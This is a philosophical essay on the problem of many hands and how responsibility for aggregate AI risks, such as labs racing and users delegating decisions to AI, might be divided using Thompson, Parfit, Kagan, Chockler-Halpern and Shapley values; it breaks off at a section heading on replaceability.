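# The problem of many hands and moral responsibility for the aggregate harms of AI development

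## What the problem of many hands is and how AI development raises it

The problem of many hands is the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for an outcome to which many parties contributed. It comes up in governments and large companies, where a bad decision may pass through dozens of offices before it causes harm, and in cases such as climate change, where most of the contributors have never met. AI development also raises the problem, because a small number of companies (frontier labs, or labs for short) build the most capable AI systems, states regulate them, and a very large number of people and firms use their systems. Some of the harms that people fear from AI would be aggregate harms, meaning harms or risks of harm that result from the combined conduct of many parties. Whether a contributor to such a harm deserves blame, whether it owes compensation and whether it ought to hold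 back are separate questions that may have different answers.

### Blaming the top, blaming everyone

The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) argued in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* that when many officials contribute in many ways to a policy, it becomes hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it. Thompson (2004) restated the argument in *The Problem of Many Hands* and criticised his colleagues for writing about public ethics as if one official gathered the facts, agonised over the dilemma and carried out the decision alone. In government, many officials share this work, so moral principles that fit a lone official have no obvious target.

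People usually give one of two answers. The hierarchical answer is to blame whoever is at the top of the chain of authority. But that person often could not have prevented the outcome, in which case punishing them is unfair. Leaders who "take responsibility" also typically suffer few consequences, as Thompson (2014) observed in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, and the search for anyone else to blame tends to stop there. When Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests came to light in 2015, for example, its chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, quickly resigned. According to Quartz's *When a company does something wrong*, he accepted responsibility but denied wrongdoing.

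The collective answer is to blame the organisation, or everyone in it. This is attractive because the organisation has the money to compensate victims and the power to reform itself. But as Thompson (2017) pointed out in *Designing Responsibility*, if only the organisation is responsible, then its members are either all equally to blame or all excused, whatever each of them did. A clerk who objected would be judged the same as the manager who overruled her. The collective answer also still involves individuals, who bear the cost of a fine and have to carry out the reforms. Thompson doesn't object to fining organisations, but he thinks fines alone are not enough.

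His own proposal is to keep asking which individuals are responsible. A person is responsible for an outcome to the extent that her act or omission was a cause of it and she did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. He thinks this test picks out more people in organisations than most assume, partly because the answer depends heavily on how one describes the outcome. In the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, for example, it may be impossible to find a person who caused "the environmental harm", but it is much easier to find people who failed to take the usual safety precautions in drilling the well. Similarly, it is probably easier to blame an AI lab for skipping a safety test it had promised to run than for "contributing to AI risk".

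Still, Thompson conceded that even after everyone has received the blame they deserve, the size of a disaster can exceed the sum of the individual faults. A dozen people might each make an ordinary mistake and together cause a catastrophe, though none of their mistakes warrants blame on that scale. Assessing each person's responsibility more carefully therefore reduces the problem of many hands but doesn't eliminate it.

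### What people mean by "responsible"

Winterkorn's two statements can be consistent because "responsible" has several meanings. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts a scheme from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart that separates causal responsibility, the responsibilities that come with a role, legal liability and moral responsibility. Slightly different distinctions are more useful for aggregate harms from AI.

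Causal responsibility is the least demanding kind of responsibility. A party has it if its conduct helped cause the outcome, even slightly. Storms and software can also cause outcomes, so causal responsibility alone does not imply blame.

Backward-looking responsibility means being open to blame or claims for what has happened. It requires more than causation, and most arguments about AI companies' responsibility concern the additional conditions.

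Legal liability means being subject to legal sanctions or to an order to pay damages. It overlaps with blame, but the two can differ. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) noted in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* that a court or legislature may designate a party to answer for a harm because it is wealthy or holds a senior position, even though it did not directly cause the harm. Thompson argued that one can judge one official more blameworthy than another without implying that the first owes a proportionately larger share of the compensation.

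Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to prevent or repair a harm, whether or not one is to blame for it. A passing doctor, for example, has a duty to help a stranger who collapses in the street. Philosophers who discuss the responsibility of groups have mostly meant the backward-looking kind, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* reports a growing interest in the forward-looking kind.

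When many parties could take on such a duty, a 2015 book by the philosopher Ibo van de Poel and his co-authors suggests giving it to the party best placed to bring about the desired result. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, a review of the book, objects that being best placed does not settle the matter, even for someone who cares only about consequences. For example, the strongest swimmer on the beach may be the best person to save a drowning man, but may already be halfway through saving two children.

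Thompson himself ended up focusing on responsibility for future failures. He proposed that after a disaster an organisation should appoint specific people to monitor its structure and change it, or recommend changes, where it makes failure likely. If they neglect this job, it will be clear whom to blame next time. These overseers need to be independent enough to resist pressure, but they also need knowledge that mostly comes from being close to the people they oversee, which makes independence harder to maintain. Thompson was also aware of the irony of addressing a problem of too many hands by involving more people.

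His example of the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 suggests that this does not make blame unnecessary. The commissioners chose not to single out individuals. Their report therefore listed failures without identifying who was responsible ("information was not shared"), and anyone who wanted to redesign the agencies could not tell from it which offices had failed. Preventing the next disaster requires finding out who did what in the last one, even if nobody intends to punish them.

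### How everyone can have an excuse

Lists of the conditions for blame vary in length. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the standard short version, with one condition about control and one about knowledge. Writers on many hands generally spell out more, because different contributors tend to fail at different points. Five conditions cover most of what they use:

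- Capacity. The party can understand what it is doing, reason about it and control itself. Ordinary adults pass. Porter and colleagues hold that AI systems are not moral agents at all, because they cannot choose not to act as they do.
- Causal contribution. The party's act or omission was a cause of the outcome.
- Knowledge. The party knew what it was doing and what might come of it, or should have known.
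- Freedom. The party could have acted otherwise and did not act under compulsion.
- Wrongdoing. The party did something faulty. Plenty of people contribute to harms without doing anything wrong, like the motorist who drives carefully and hits a child who runs out.

Some philosophers reject the condition about causation. They think blame depends only on what goes on inside the agent, not on what her act happens to bring about. On that view, a contributor cannot escape blame by showing that its act made no difference. Most of the literature on many hands keeps the condition.

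Suppose a ferry sinks because water comes in through a worn door seal. A deckhand had reported the wear but had no authority to keep the ship in port. The captain had that authority, but the report went to head office in the weekly post and she had no reason to suspect a problem. An inspector had signed the safety certificate six months earlier without going aboard. This was a clear breach of duty, but the seal was sound then, so even the most careful inspection would have found nothing. The loading officer took on two more lorries, which kept the ferry within its legal weight limit but brought the door down to the waterline.

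The deckhand was not free to stop the ship from sailing, and the captain did not know about the seal. The inspector did wrong, but this did not contribute to the sinking, while the loading officer contributed to it without doing anything wrong. Each of them has a decent excuse. Yet it would be odd to call the sinking bad luck, because the company as a whole knew about the seal, could have kept the ship in port, and ran a reporting system that kept the information from the people who could act on it. Thompson noticed that in real organisations, the people who could fix a defect often did not know about it, though they usually should have, and the people who did know could not fix it.

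Van de Poel and his co-authors address this situation in their 2015 book. According to their definition, as quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the problem of many hands occurs when one can reasonably hold the collective morally responsible for an outcome but cannot reasonably hold any of the individuals morally responsible for it. "Reasonably" here concerns whether blame would be fair, so a case in which a guilty person merely escapes detection does not meet the definition.

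*The Problem of Many Hands* (van de Poel, Nihlén Fahlquist and colleagues, 2011), an earlier paper from much the same group, works through climate change as an example and then proposes a looser definition: "a gap in the distribution of responsibility" that one may consider morally problematic. Whether a gap is problematic depends on why one wanted to distribute responsibility. A gap may be acceptable if the aim is to blame those who deserve it, since perhaps nobody does. But if the aim is to prevent a harm, a gap means that nobody is working on preventing it.

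The difference between the definitions matters for AI. The ferry company is a collective, but rival labs do not form a company. If there is no collective to hold responsible, the labs do not present a problem of many hands on the 2015 wording, however little blame each of them bears. On the 2011 wording they might. The book has a category that may cover them. Besides organised groups and people acting jointly, it recognises loose collections of agents who share no aim but whom one can reasonably expect to organise themselves to avoid a harm. Whether competing labs are such a collection, and whether any group can itself deserve blame, are disputed, so it is safer to start from the broader sense of the problem, the difficulty of holding anyone responsible.

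A small change to the ferry story could also make someone responsible. If the captain had heard a rumour about the seal, or if the person who set up the weekly post still worked at head office, one of the excuses would fail. A claim that nobody is responsible requires every excuse to hold, so one has to check the excuses of AI developers one at a time.

### From computers to AI

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, brought the problem to computing in a 1996 paper, *Accountability in a Computerized Society*. She worried that as societies increasingly relied on computers for consequential functions, harms would occur that nobody answered for, sometimes out of honest puzzlement and sometimes on purpose. She adopted the philosopher Joel Feinberg's view that a person is to blame for a harm if she caused it through a faulty action, and described four barriers to accountability, including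 many hands. Twenty-five years later, Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, revisited the four barriers and described what each one obscures.

The problem of many hands makes it hard to trace who caused a harm, because so many people had a part in the system. Treating "bugs" as inevitable makes it hard to see that an error was someone's fault. Blaming the computer shifts responsibility to a machine from the people who should answer for the harm. Software companies have also owned their products while disclaiming liability for them, typically through terms of service that the customer accepts by opening the package or clicking a button, so they can escape accountability even where the blame is clear. A company can use these last three barriers to avoid accountability even when few people contributed to the system.

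Cooper and colleagues argue that machine learning raises all of the barriers. A programmer who writes explicit rules can point to the rule that went wrong, but a machine-learning system gets its behaviour from data, and it is often hard to trace where the data came from or explain why the model produced a given output. They conclude that, besides establishing who was at fault, someone has to specify who must answer, for what, to whom and under which circumstances, and that people may go on contesting each of those. Porter and colleagues likewise say that AI makes the problem of many hands worse, with designers, safety engineers, managers, operators and regulators all influencing what one system does.

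The problem of many hands is easily confused with the responsibility gap, which the philosopher Andreas Matthias described in 2004. People ordinarily hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does, on the assumption that one of them can predict and control it. But a machine that keeps learning while in use may behave in ways that neither could have predicted. Matthias argued that neither can then fairly be blamed, and nobody else can be either. The two problems can occur separately, since a responsibility gap can arise with a single developer, and the ferry case involved many hands but no learning machine.

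A rough way to tell the two problems apart is to imagine that one person had done everything the contributors did, knowing everything that any of them knew. If it would then be clear whom to blame, the difficulty came from many hands. If that person could still say "I had no way of knowing that it would do that", the difficulty is the one Matthias describes, or a related one. Van de Poel and Sand describe a related difficulty in which new technologies, including AI, may carry risks that nobody can know about before they occur.

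Real cases often have both. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, a reply to a proposal by the philosopher Sven Nyholm, discusses automated cars. Sprawling networks of developers with no clear hierarchy often build these cars, so even if some humans are in principle responsible for a crash, it is hard to settle in advance who is in command.

### The race case and the delegation case

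Most of this work concerns many people contributing to one system or to the failure of one organisation, but the largest worries about AI concern many organisations contributing to one outcome. That problem is harder in at least one respect, because Thompson's overseers get their authority from the organisation that appoints them, and competing firms have no shared head office that could appoint any.

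Aggregate harms from AI also differ a great deal among themselves, and two test cases mark out the range. Both are simplified on purpose.

In the race case, a few labs, say five, develop AI fast, and each adds a large share of a common risk. Each lab has managers who make decisions, knows roughly what the other four are doing, and could slow down, though it would lose some ground. There may be no damage yet for anyone to answer for, but there can already be a duty to prevent it.

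In the delegation case, very many users and firms each hand a little more decision-making to AI systems. A hospital lets a system rank its waiting list, a bank lets one approve loans, and an employer lets one read job applications. Each step may be sensible, even an improvement, but people could collectively lose the ability to check or correct decisions that matter to them. Nissenbaum feared something close to this in 1996, when machines were far less capable. The case also resembles a class of technologies that the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where a great many actors each have reason to do something slightly damaging and the combined effect devastates civilisation.

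The number and size of the contributors affect nearly every condition for blame. If one splits the outcome equally, which is crude, each of five labs is responsible for a fifth of it and each of ten million users for a ten-millionth. A share that small may not count as a contribution, depending on how one measures contribution. A lab with a research staff almost certainly knows it is in a race, whereas the hospital sees its own waiting list but not what banks and employers are doing. It is also much easier to argue that a lab acts wrongly by imposing a large risk on everyone than that the hospital acts wrongly by adopting a useful tool. As an excuse, a lab will tend to say that its rivals would have gone ahead anyway, and a user that one more user changes nothing.

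The remedies differ too, because five chief executives can negotiate an agreement and each can notice if another breaks it, but ten million users cannot negotiate with one another. For users, the realistic options are for someone else to make rules or redesign the products.

That last option complicates the picture of the delegation case as a crowd of tiny contributors. A lab that builds the systems people delegate to, markets them for exactly this use and makes it awkward to keep a human in charge contributes to a very large number of those ten million small decisions. The lab may therefore be a large contributor even though each of its customers is a negligible one.

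## How much one lab contributes to a shared risk

A party that contributed nothing to a harm has a good excuse, so it matters how much one lab adds to a shared risk. In the race case, one lab probably adds a fairly large amount. In the delegation case, a single user can seem to add nothing, though philosophers have disagreed since the 1970s about whether this is true. Some cases also involve overdetermination, meaning the outcome would have occurred even if any one contributor had not taken part.

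### One lab out of five

In an invented example, five labs are racing and each runs a 2% risk of causing a catastrophe. The risks are independent, meaning that a failure at one lab doesn't change the chance of a failure at another. The probability that all five labs avoid catastrophe is 0.98^5, or about 90.4%, so the joint risk is about 9.6%. If one lab stops and nothing else changes, the risk falls to 1 − 0.98^4, or about 7.8%. That lab's marginal contribution (the difference its conduct makes, given what the others do) is therefore about 1.8 percentage points.

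If the catastrophe would kill a million people, a lab that stopped would save about 18,000 lives in expectation, meaning on average over many repetitions of the gamble. Nobody knows the real risk, and the 2% figure is used only to keep the arithmetic easy. But a lab would have to run a far smaller risk than this before it could call its contribution negligible.

How much one lab adds to the total risk depends on whether the labs' risks are independent. Suppose instead that all five labs use the same training method, which has a 2% chance of containing a hidden flaw that would cause the same catastrophe whichever lab used it. Then the risk is 2% whether one lab or all five use the method, and one lab stopping does not reduce it. Real risks are probably somewhere in between, since labs copy one another's methods but also make their own mistakes. The example also assumes that nothing else changes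 when a lab stops, though rivals may well react by speeding up or slowing down.

A lab's contribution also depends on how dangerous the other labs are. It equals the lab's own risk multiplied by the probability that none of the others causes a catastrophe, which here gives 0.02 × 0.98^4, or about 1.8 percentage points. If the other four each ran a 50% risk, the figure would be 0.02 × 0.5^4, or about an eighth of a percentage point. The lab would be as dangerous as before, but stopping would reduce the total risk much less, because one of the others would probably cause a catastrophe anyway. It would be strange if the lab deserved less blame because its rivals had become more reckless.

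A lab might try to excuse its contribution to a shared risk with an argument from the ethics of climate change. Sinnott-Armstrong (2005), in *It's Not My Fault*, surveyed the moral principles that might give individuals a duty to cut their greenhouse gas emissions and found none that he could defend. His test case, as a University of Colorado course handout describes it, is a Sunday afternoon joyride in an SUV. He admits that this feels wrong, but the obvious reason, that it harms other people, is hard to establish. *Climate Change and Individual Responsibility* (Blog of the APA, 2016) gives the example of someone injured in a flood thirty-five years from now. The flood would have happened without the driver's emissions, and those emissions alone would not have come close to causing it.

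According to a College of Charleston outline of his paper, Sinnott-Armstrong accepts that it is morally better not to drive wastefully and that people might be justified in publicly condemning the habit. He denies only that an individual driver violates an obligation by driving this way.

One can still assign the driver a share of the damage. Gesang's *Utilitarianism and Heuristics* describes a calculation that divides a person's emissions by the total emissions responsible for climate change and multiplies the result by the total harm. He points out that this ignores how likely the person's emissions are to have any effect, so it is not a calculation of expected harm.

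The labs in the five-lab example cannot make much use of the joyrider's excuse, because if one of them stopped, the chance of catastrophe would fall by almost a fifth. Nobody could detect the effect of the driver staying at home. A catastrophe in the example would also come from a particular lab's system, while nobody can trace a flood to a particular car.

### A bean from every plate

In 1975 the philosopher Jonathan Glover invented the best-known case of a harm made up of contributions too small to notice. A hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred tribesmen are eating lunch, and each bandit eats one tribesman's lunch. A week later they come back with moral qualms. As Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) tells the story, they notice that each lunch consists of 100 beans, and that one bean gives so little pleasure that nobody would miss it. So each bandit takes one bean from each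 of the hundred plates. The villagers lose all 10,000 beans, as before, but each bandit can now say that he made no noticeable difference to anybody.

Glover thought the bandits had no excuse. He drew from their case what he called the Principle of Divisibility, which Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) sets out. Under this principle, when many tiny acts add up to a noticeable harm, each act counts as a fraction of that harm instead of as zero. Each bandit is therefore responsible for 100 beans, or one lunch. Likewise, if a million employers together make it impossible for rejected applicants to get a person to look at their case, each employer is responsible for a millionth of that loss.

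Derek Parfit described a version with much greater harm to the victims in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A torturer who turns a dial from 1 to 1,000 and causes a victim agony obviously acts wrongly. In a variation that the New Statesman retells, a thousand torturers have a thousand victims, and each torturer turns every victim's dial by one notch. By the end all the victims are in agony, but Parfit called these people harmless torturers because no victim can feel the difference that one notch makes.

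He thought that people who excuse such acts are making mistakes in "moral mathematics", and he listed five:

- Sharing out the total. If five people together save 25 lives, it is tempting to credit each of them with five. But if four would have been enough, the fifth saved nobody and should have gone to help someone else.
- Ignoring what people do together. An act may be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if the act makes no difference on its own.
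- Ignoring small chances. In an earlier exchange, Parfit (1981), in *Correspondence*, took the chance that one vote decides an American presidential election to be 1 in 100 million. But the better candidate's victory would benefit all Americans, and there are more than 100 million of them. The expected benefit of one vote is therefore larger than the benefit to one average American.
- Ignoring small effects on many people.
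- Ignoring effects that nobody can perceive.

Glover's principle comes close to the first mistake, but this causes no error in his own example, because each bandit does remove 100 beans. The last mistake can also arise in real cases. In *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, Shrader-Frechette (1987) pointed out that the Chernobyl explosion and the Bhopal gas leak killed some people, made others ill, and did many more slight harms that were allegedly painless and imperceptible. She agreed with Parfit about such cases.

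Parfit himself came to doubt the second item on the list. In the rough draft *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) wrote that the mistake had been his, and that one never needs to appeal to the effects of what people do together. If he was right, anyone who wants to condemn the harmless torturers by appeal to consequences has to find something wrong with what each of them does separately.

### The chance of being the trigger

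Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, examined what difference one person's act makes when many people together cause harm. He rejected dividing the total among them, because a person's share of what a group brings about doesn't show what her own act changed. He argued instead that in most such cases, each person risks making a large difference.

His main example is a supermarket chicken. The butcher orders a crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25, so most purchases have no effect on how many chickens farmers raise. But a customer who does not know how sales are going has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is one chicken. The size of the crate does not change this result, because a larger crate makes each purchase less likely to trigger an order but increases the order in the same proportion. In general, if every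 T acts trigger a harm H, one act has an expected harm of (1/T) × H.

Whether a customer's purchase makes a difference depends on the day's total, not on their place in the queue. If the butcher sells 67 chickens, he orders two crates, and he would have ordered two if he had sold 66, so no single customer made a difference, not even the fiftieth. If he sells exactly 50, every customer made a difference, because he would have ordered only one crate if any of them had stayed away. A customer who doesn't know the total still has a 1 in 25 chance that it will be a multiple of 25 and that their purchase will make a difference. Kagan accepts that a customer who knew there would be exactly 66 other sales would do no harm to chickens by buying one, at least if the purchase did not encourage anyone else to buy.

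The same reasoning can apply to delegation. Suppose a college that trains human recruiters closes a 50-place course each time another 1,000 employers hand their hiring to AI systems. An employer who knows nothing else about the college should expect that handing over its own hiring will eliminate 50/1,000, or one twentieth, of a place.

But people often know roughly how close the total is to a threshold. In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Budolfson (2018) imagines a man who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of each month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000 of them. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. Kagan's averaging suggests that each sale leads to about one extra T-shirt, since 5,000 additional sales would lead to 5,000 additional shirts. But a customer who knows the sales record also knows that the total is extremely unlikely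 to be exactly 18,001, so the expected effect of one purchase is close to zero.

Budolfson thinks real supply chains have slack like this at every stage. Supermarkets sell out-of-date meat to dog food plants, for example, and ranchers can feed their cattle less when conditions are bad instead of changing the size of the herd. The slack can be small as long as it is reliable. Someone who switches off the lights at home likewise changes the neighbourhood's voltage too little for the power company to measure.

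Norcross, who in 2004 had made much the same argument as Kagan, later replied that these objections do not undermine the original calculations, and that even quite different calculations could still justify giving up meat.

Budolfson seems right about the logic. One can use (1/T) × H only if one has no idea how close the total is to a threshold, and whether anyone knows that little is a factual question. Still, slack is less reassuring in the delegation case than in the T-shirt case, because the man in the basement has sold about the same number of shirts for years. If more employers hand their hiring to AI each year, the slack will eventually run out, and each employer who joins brings that date slightly closer.

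Slack is also an excuse only for small contributors. Someone who bought 5,000 T-shirts would push sales past 18,000 in any ordinary month. A lab that supplies a fifth of the employers who use AI in hiring is more like that customer than like someone who buys one shirt.

The harmless torturers are a harder case for Kagan, because no single switch seems to make the victim's pain worse. He argues that this can't be true of every switch. Suppose a victim is wired to a machine with a thousand switches and is asked at each setting whether he is in pain. With no switches on, he says no. If each setting felt exactly like the one before, he would still say no with all thousand on, despite being in agony. So at least one switch must change how he feels, even if the only sign is that he hesitates slightly longer before answering. A torturer who flips a switch therefore risks making the pain worse, just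 as a customer risks triggering an order.

In a reply to Kagan the same year, *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm*, Nefsky objected that some harms may have no sharp trigger. If a village overfishes its lake, there may be no particular fish whose removal takes the stock from healthy to unhealthy, because there is no exact boundary between the two. Delegation looks similar, since it would be odd to claim that people lose the ability to check the decisions that affect them exactly when the 40,000th employer automates its hiring.

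Budolfson quotes a simple argument for Kagan's side from the philosopher Allan Gibbard. The effect of n acts is the sum of the effect of the first act, the effect of the second given the first, and so on. If the sum is calamitous, the individual effects cannot all be zero. This is hard to fault if there is a definite amount of harm after each act, but someone who believes in vague harms will deny that there always is. In *Making a vague difference*, Gunnemyr (2024) agrees with Nefsky that Kagan's own argument has serious shortcomings, but he defends Kagan's conclusion because he thinks our best theories of vagueness imply a threshold in every such case. According to one of these theories, there is an exact number of fish at which the stock stops being healthy, but people cannot find out what it is.

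Even if there is always a threshold, crossing it may do little harm. People's ability to check decisions might only go from clear to very slightly doubtful. As *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) reports, Nefsky later objected that appeals to expected value rest either on an extremely small chance of making a difference or on a chance of making only a tiny difference. Neither description fits the five-lab example, in which a lab has nearly a 2% chance of making the difference between catastrophe and safety, though both may fit a single employer. Nefsky thinks an act can help to bring about a harm without making a difference to it, so a negligible expected effect might not fully excuse the act.

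### When the harm would have happened anyway

The usual test of whether an act caused a harm is whether the harm would have happened without it. This "but-for" test is enough in many cases, but it fails when there are more contributors than the harm requires.

Suppose instead that outside inspectors can closely watch two racing labs but not three, so a disaster is certain once three or more are racing. All five race, and the disaster happens. If any one lab had stopped, four would still have been racing, one more than it takes to cause the disaster. No single lab caused the disaster according to the but-for test, but it would be absurd to conclude that the labs' racing had nothing to do with it.

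In *Responsibility and Blame*, the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern (2004) proposed a way to measure contributions in such cases. They start with a candidate who wins an election by 11 votes to 0. No single vote made a difference, but each would have if enough of the others had gone the other way. If five of those votes had gone to his opponent, the result would have been 6–5 and each of the winner's six remaining votes would have been decisive.

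Their "degree of responsibility" is 1/(1+k), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make a party's act decisive. Each voter in the 11–0 election gets 1/6, because five others would have to switch. In a 6–5 election, each person who voted for the winner gets 1, because no one else would have to switch. In a 1,001–0 election, each voter gets 1/501. Anyone whose act was not a cause of the outcome gets 0.

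Each of the five racing labs gets 1/3, because its decision settles whether there is a disaster only if exactly two others are racing, and for that two of the other four would have to stop. If the inspectors can cope with more labs, a disaster requires more labs to race and the figure is higher. Each of the five gets 1/2 if a disaster requires four racing labs, and 1 if it requires all five.

The measure can also handle contributors of different sizes. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) describes a voter whose block of eight votes is decisive on its own, which gives him a degree of responsibility of 1. A second voter with less weight would become decisive if the first split his block 4–4, so the second gets 1/2. Similarly, a lab that does so much of the dangerous work that the disaster could not happen without it would score higher than the smaller labs.

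Chockler and Halpern use a different measure for blame, because contributors do not always know what they are contributing to. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. One rifle has live bullets and the others have blanks, but no marksman knows which he has. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. But each has a "degree of blame" of 1/10, which is the degree of responsibility he should have expected to have before he fired.

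A lab can make the same calculation. Suppose it is one of five labs, knows that all five will race, and thinks a disaster is equally likely to require three racing labs or all five. Its expected degree of responsibility is the average of 1/3 and 1, which is 2/3. Chockler and Halpern add that what someone should have known may matter more than what they did know. If so, a lab cannot lower its expected responsibility by avoiding research into how dangerous the race is.

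### Dividing up the total

Degrees of responsibility do not add up to a fixed total. The five labs' scores of 1/3 add up to 5/3, and those of the six winning voters in a 6–5 election add up to 6. The scores still measure how close each party came to being decisive, but they are awkward to use for dividing total responsibility among the parties.

But-for differences do not add up to the joint risk either. In the original example with independent 2% risks, each lab makes a difference of 1.84 points. The five differences total 9.2 points, which leaves about 0.4 points of the joint risk unassigned. This gap grows quickly as the individual risks increase. If each lab ran a 50% risk, the joint risk would be 96.9%, but a lab that stopped would reduce it by only 3.1 points. The five differences would then total about 16 points, leaving more than 80 points unassigned.

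The Shapley value, a method from game theory, solves this problem by averaging how much a lab adds to the risk over all the possible orders in which the labs could join the race. In this example, the first lab to join adds 2 percentage points, the second 1.96, the third 1.92, the fourth 1.88 and the fifth 1.84. Each adds slightly less than the one before because it is slightly more likely that another lab will cause a catastrophe anyway. It would be arbitrary to give a lab a smaller share because it happened to join late, and averaging avoids this. Each lab comes first, second, third, fourth and fifth equally often, so its average contribution is 1.92 points, and the five shares add up to the full 9.6.

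Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, apply this method to agents that act under uncertainty and differ in how well they can prevent a harm. Two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction, and neither brakes. If the first car had braked, it would have failed to stop with probability 0.2, and the second would have failed with probability 0.6. To work out what a group of agents contributes, Mu and Najib hold the group to what it did and assume that everyone else does their best to prevent the crash:

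- If neither car brakes, a crash is certain.
- If only the second car brakes, the probability of a crash is 0.6.
- If only the first car brakes, it is 0.2.
- If both brake, it is 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.12.

The first car's failure to brake raises the probability of a crash from 0.12 to 0.6 if the second car brakes, and from 0.2 to 1 if it does not. The first car's share is the average of these increases, 0.48 and 0.8, which is 0.64. The second car's share is the average of 0.08 and 0.4, which is 0.24. The two shares add up to 0.88. The remaining 0.12 is the probability of a crash when both cars brake. They could not have eliminated this risk, so neither is responsible for it.

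The first car gets the larger share because it was better able to stop. If this carries over to the race case, a lab that could easily make its systems safer but doesn't would get a larger share than a rival that lacks the means.

The three measures come apart most clearly in the overdetermined case. With five labs racing, the results for a disaster that is certain once enough of them race are as follows:

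| Racing labs needed for a disaster | Difference if one lab stops | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| 3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| 4 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/5 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1/5 |

Each lab's Shapley share is always a fifth because the labs are interchangeable. An equal split is reasonable if the aim is to divide a bill (though courts have their own rules for apportioning damages), but it makes the Shapley value a poor guide to what a lab should do. Relying on it repeats the first mistake Parfit identified. If five people together save 25 lives, each has a Shapley share of five lives, even if four of them would have been enough. Someone who relied on her share would stay with the group when she could have saved another person elsewhere.

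If five labs are equally responsible for a disaster that only three are needed to cause, one lab prevents nothing by stopping alone. It would prevent the disaster if two others also stopped, which gives it a reason to look for two that will. The useful figure for its decisions is the expected difference it can make, including its effect on what other labs do.

### What the numbers cannot settle

All of these figures depend on the question asked, and the answer to some reasonable questions is zero. Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, treat an agent as responsible for a harm only if it could at some point have guaranteed that the harm would not happen, whatever anyone else did. They imagine three factories and three lakes, where each factory has to dump its waste in one of two lakes, and the fish die in any lake that receives waste from two factories.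 If all three factories choose at the same time, none can guarantee that every fish survives, so none is responsible when fish die.

Mohsen and Naumov show that changing who controls the factories can close this gap. Suppose the factories choose in turn. If one company controls the second and third factories, it can always send their waste to the two lakes that the first factory left clean, so it is responsible whenever fish die. If one company controls the first and second factories instead, the gap remains, because the company cannot control the third factory and may leave it with no safe choice. They also study "peer oversight", in which, whenever harm occurs, at least a given number of agents could each have prevented it.

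This definition is useful for designing an organisation, but it is too lenient as a test of whether a lab is to blame. Each of the five labs can eliminate only its own risk, so none can guarantee that there will be no catastrophe. By this definition none of them would be responsible, even though each adds nearly 2 percentage points to the risk. If all five merged, the new company could prevent the catastrophe and would therefore be responsible for it, but the merger alone would not make the world any safer.

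The answers also depend on how one describes the events. Chockler and Halpern discuss two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. If the model records only who threw, both children caused the bottle to break. If it also records whose rock hit, Suzy has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 and Billy has 0. Two labs about to release the same dangerous system a week apart could similarly disagree about which description is right, and the formula would not resolve the disagreement.

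Even an agreed figure measures causal contribution, not blame. Mu and Najib say they are not trying to formalise moral responsibility. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out people's intentions and the alternatives open to them. Their example is Harry Truman, who was undoubtedly partly responsible, in their sense, for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. To decide whether he acted wrongly, one would also have to consider what else he could have done and what would have followed. A fifth of the causal contribution also does not imply a fifth of the blame, since two people who plan and carry out a murder together are each to blame for the whole murder.

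The choice of alternative can also change the figure. In the five-lab example, 1.8 points is the difference in joint risk between the lab racing and the lab stopping. Suppose the lab could instead have developed the same systems slowly, with a risk of 0.5%. Then its haste adds 1.5 percentage points to its own risk and about 1.4 points to the joint risk. The lab is at fault for those 1.4 points if developing AI slowly would have been permissible, and for the full 1.8 if no company should impose even a 0.5% risk of catastrophe on everyone else.

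## The argument that someone else would build it anyway

In the five-lab example, the joint risk falls from 9.6% to 7.8% if one lab stops and the other four carry on as before. The lab's managers might reply that the other four would instead hire its engineers, take its customers and run the risks it had given up. This is the replaceability argument, the claim that a party does no wrong, or less wrong, because someone else would have done the same.

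People who use the argument can mean two quite different things. Some mean "our stopping changes nothing", which one can call the no-difference version:

1. If our lab stops, other labs will expand until the total risk is as high as before.
2. In that case, nobody would be any safer if we stopped.
3. A lab does wrong by running a risk only if somebody would be safer without it.
4. So our lab does no wrong by carrying on.

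Others mean "we are safer than whoever would replace us", the safer-hands version:

1. If our lab stops, a more dangerous one will take its place, and the total risk will be higher.
2. A lab may run a risk of its own if this lowers the total risk.
3. So our lab may carry on.

A lab can't rely on both the no-difference version and the safer-hands version, because stopping can't both leave the risk unchanged and make it worse. If stopping would change nothing, continuing changes nothing either, so the lab has no public-spirited reason to continue, only a private one such as profit. The safer-hands version, if it is sound, does give the lab a public-spirited reason to continue.

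### How complete the replacement has to be

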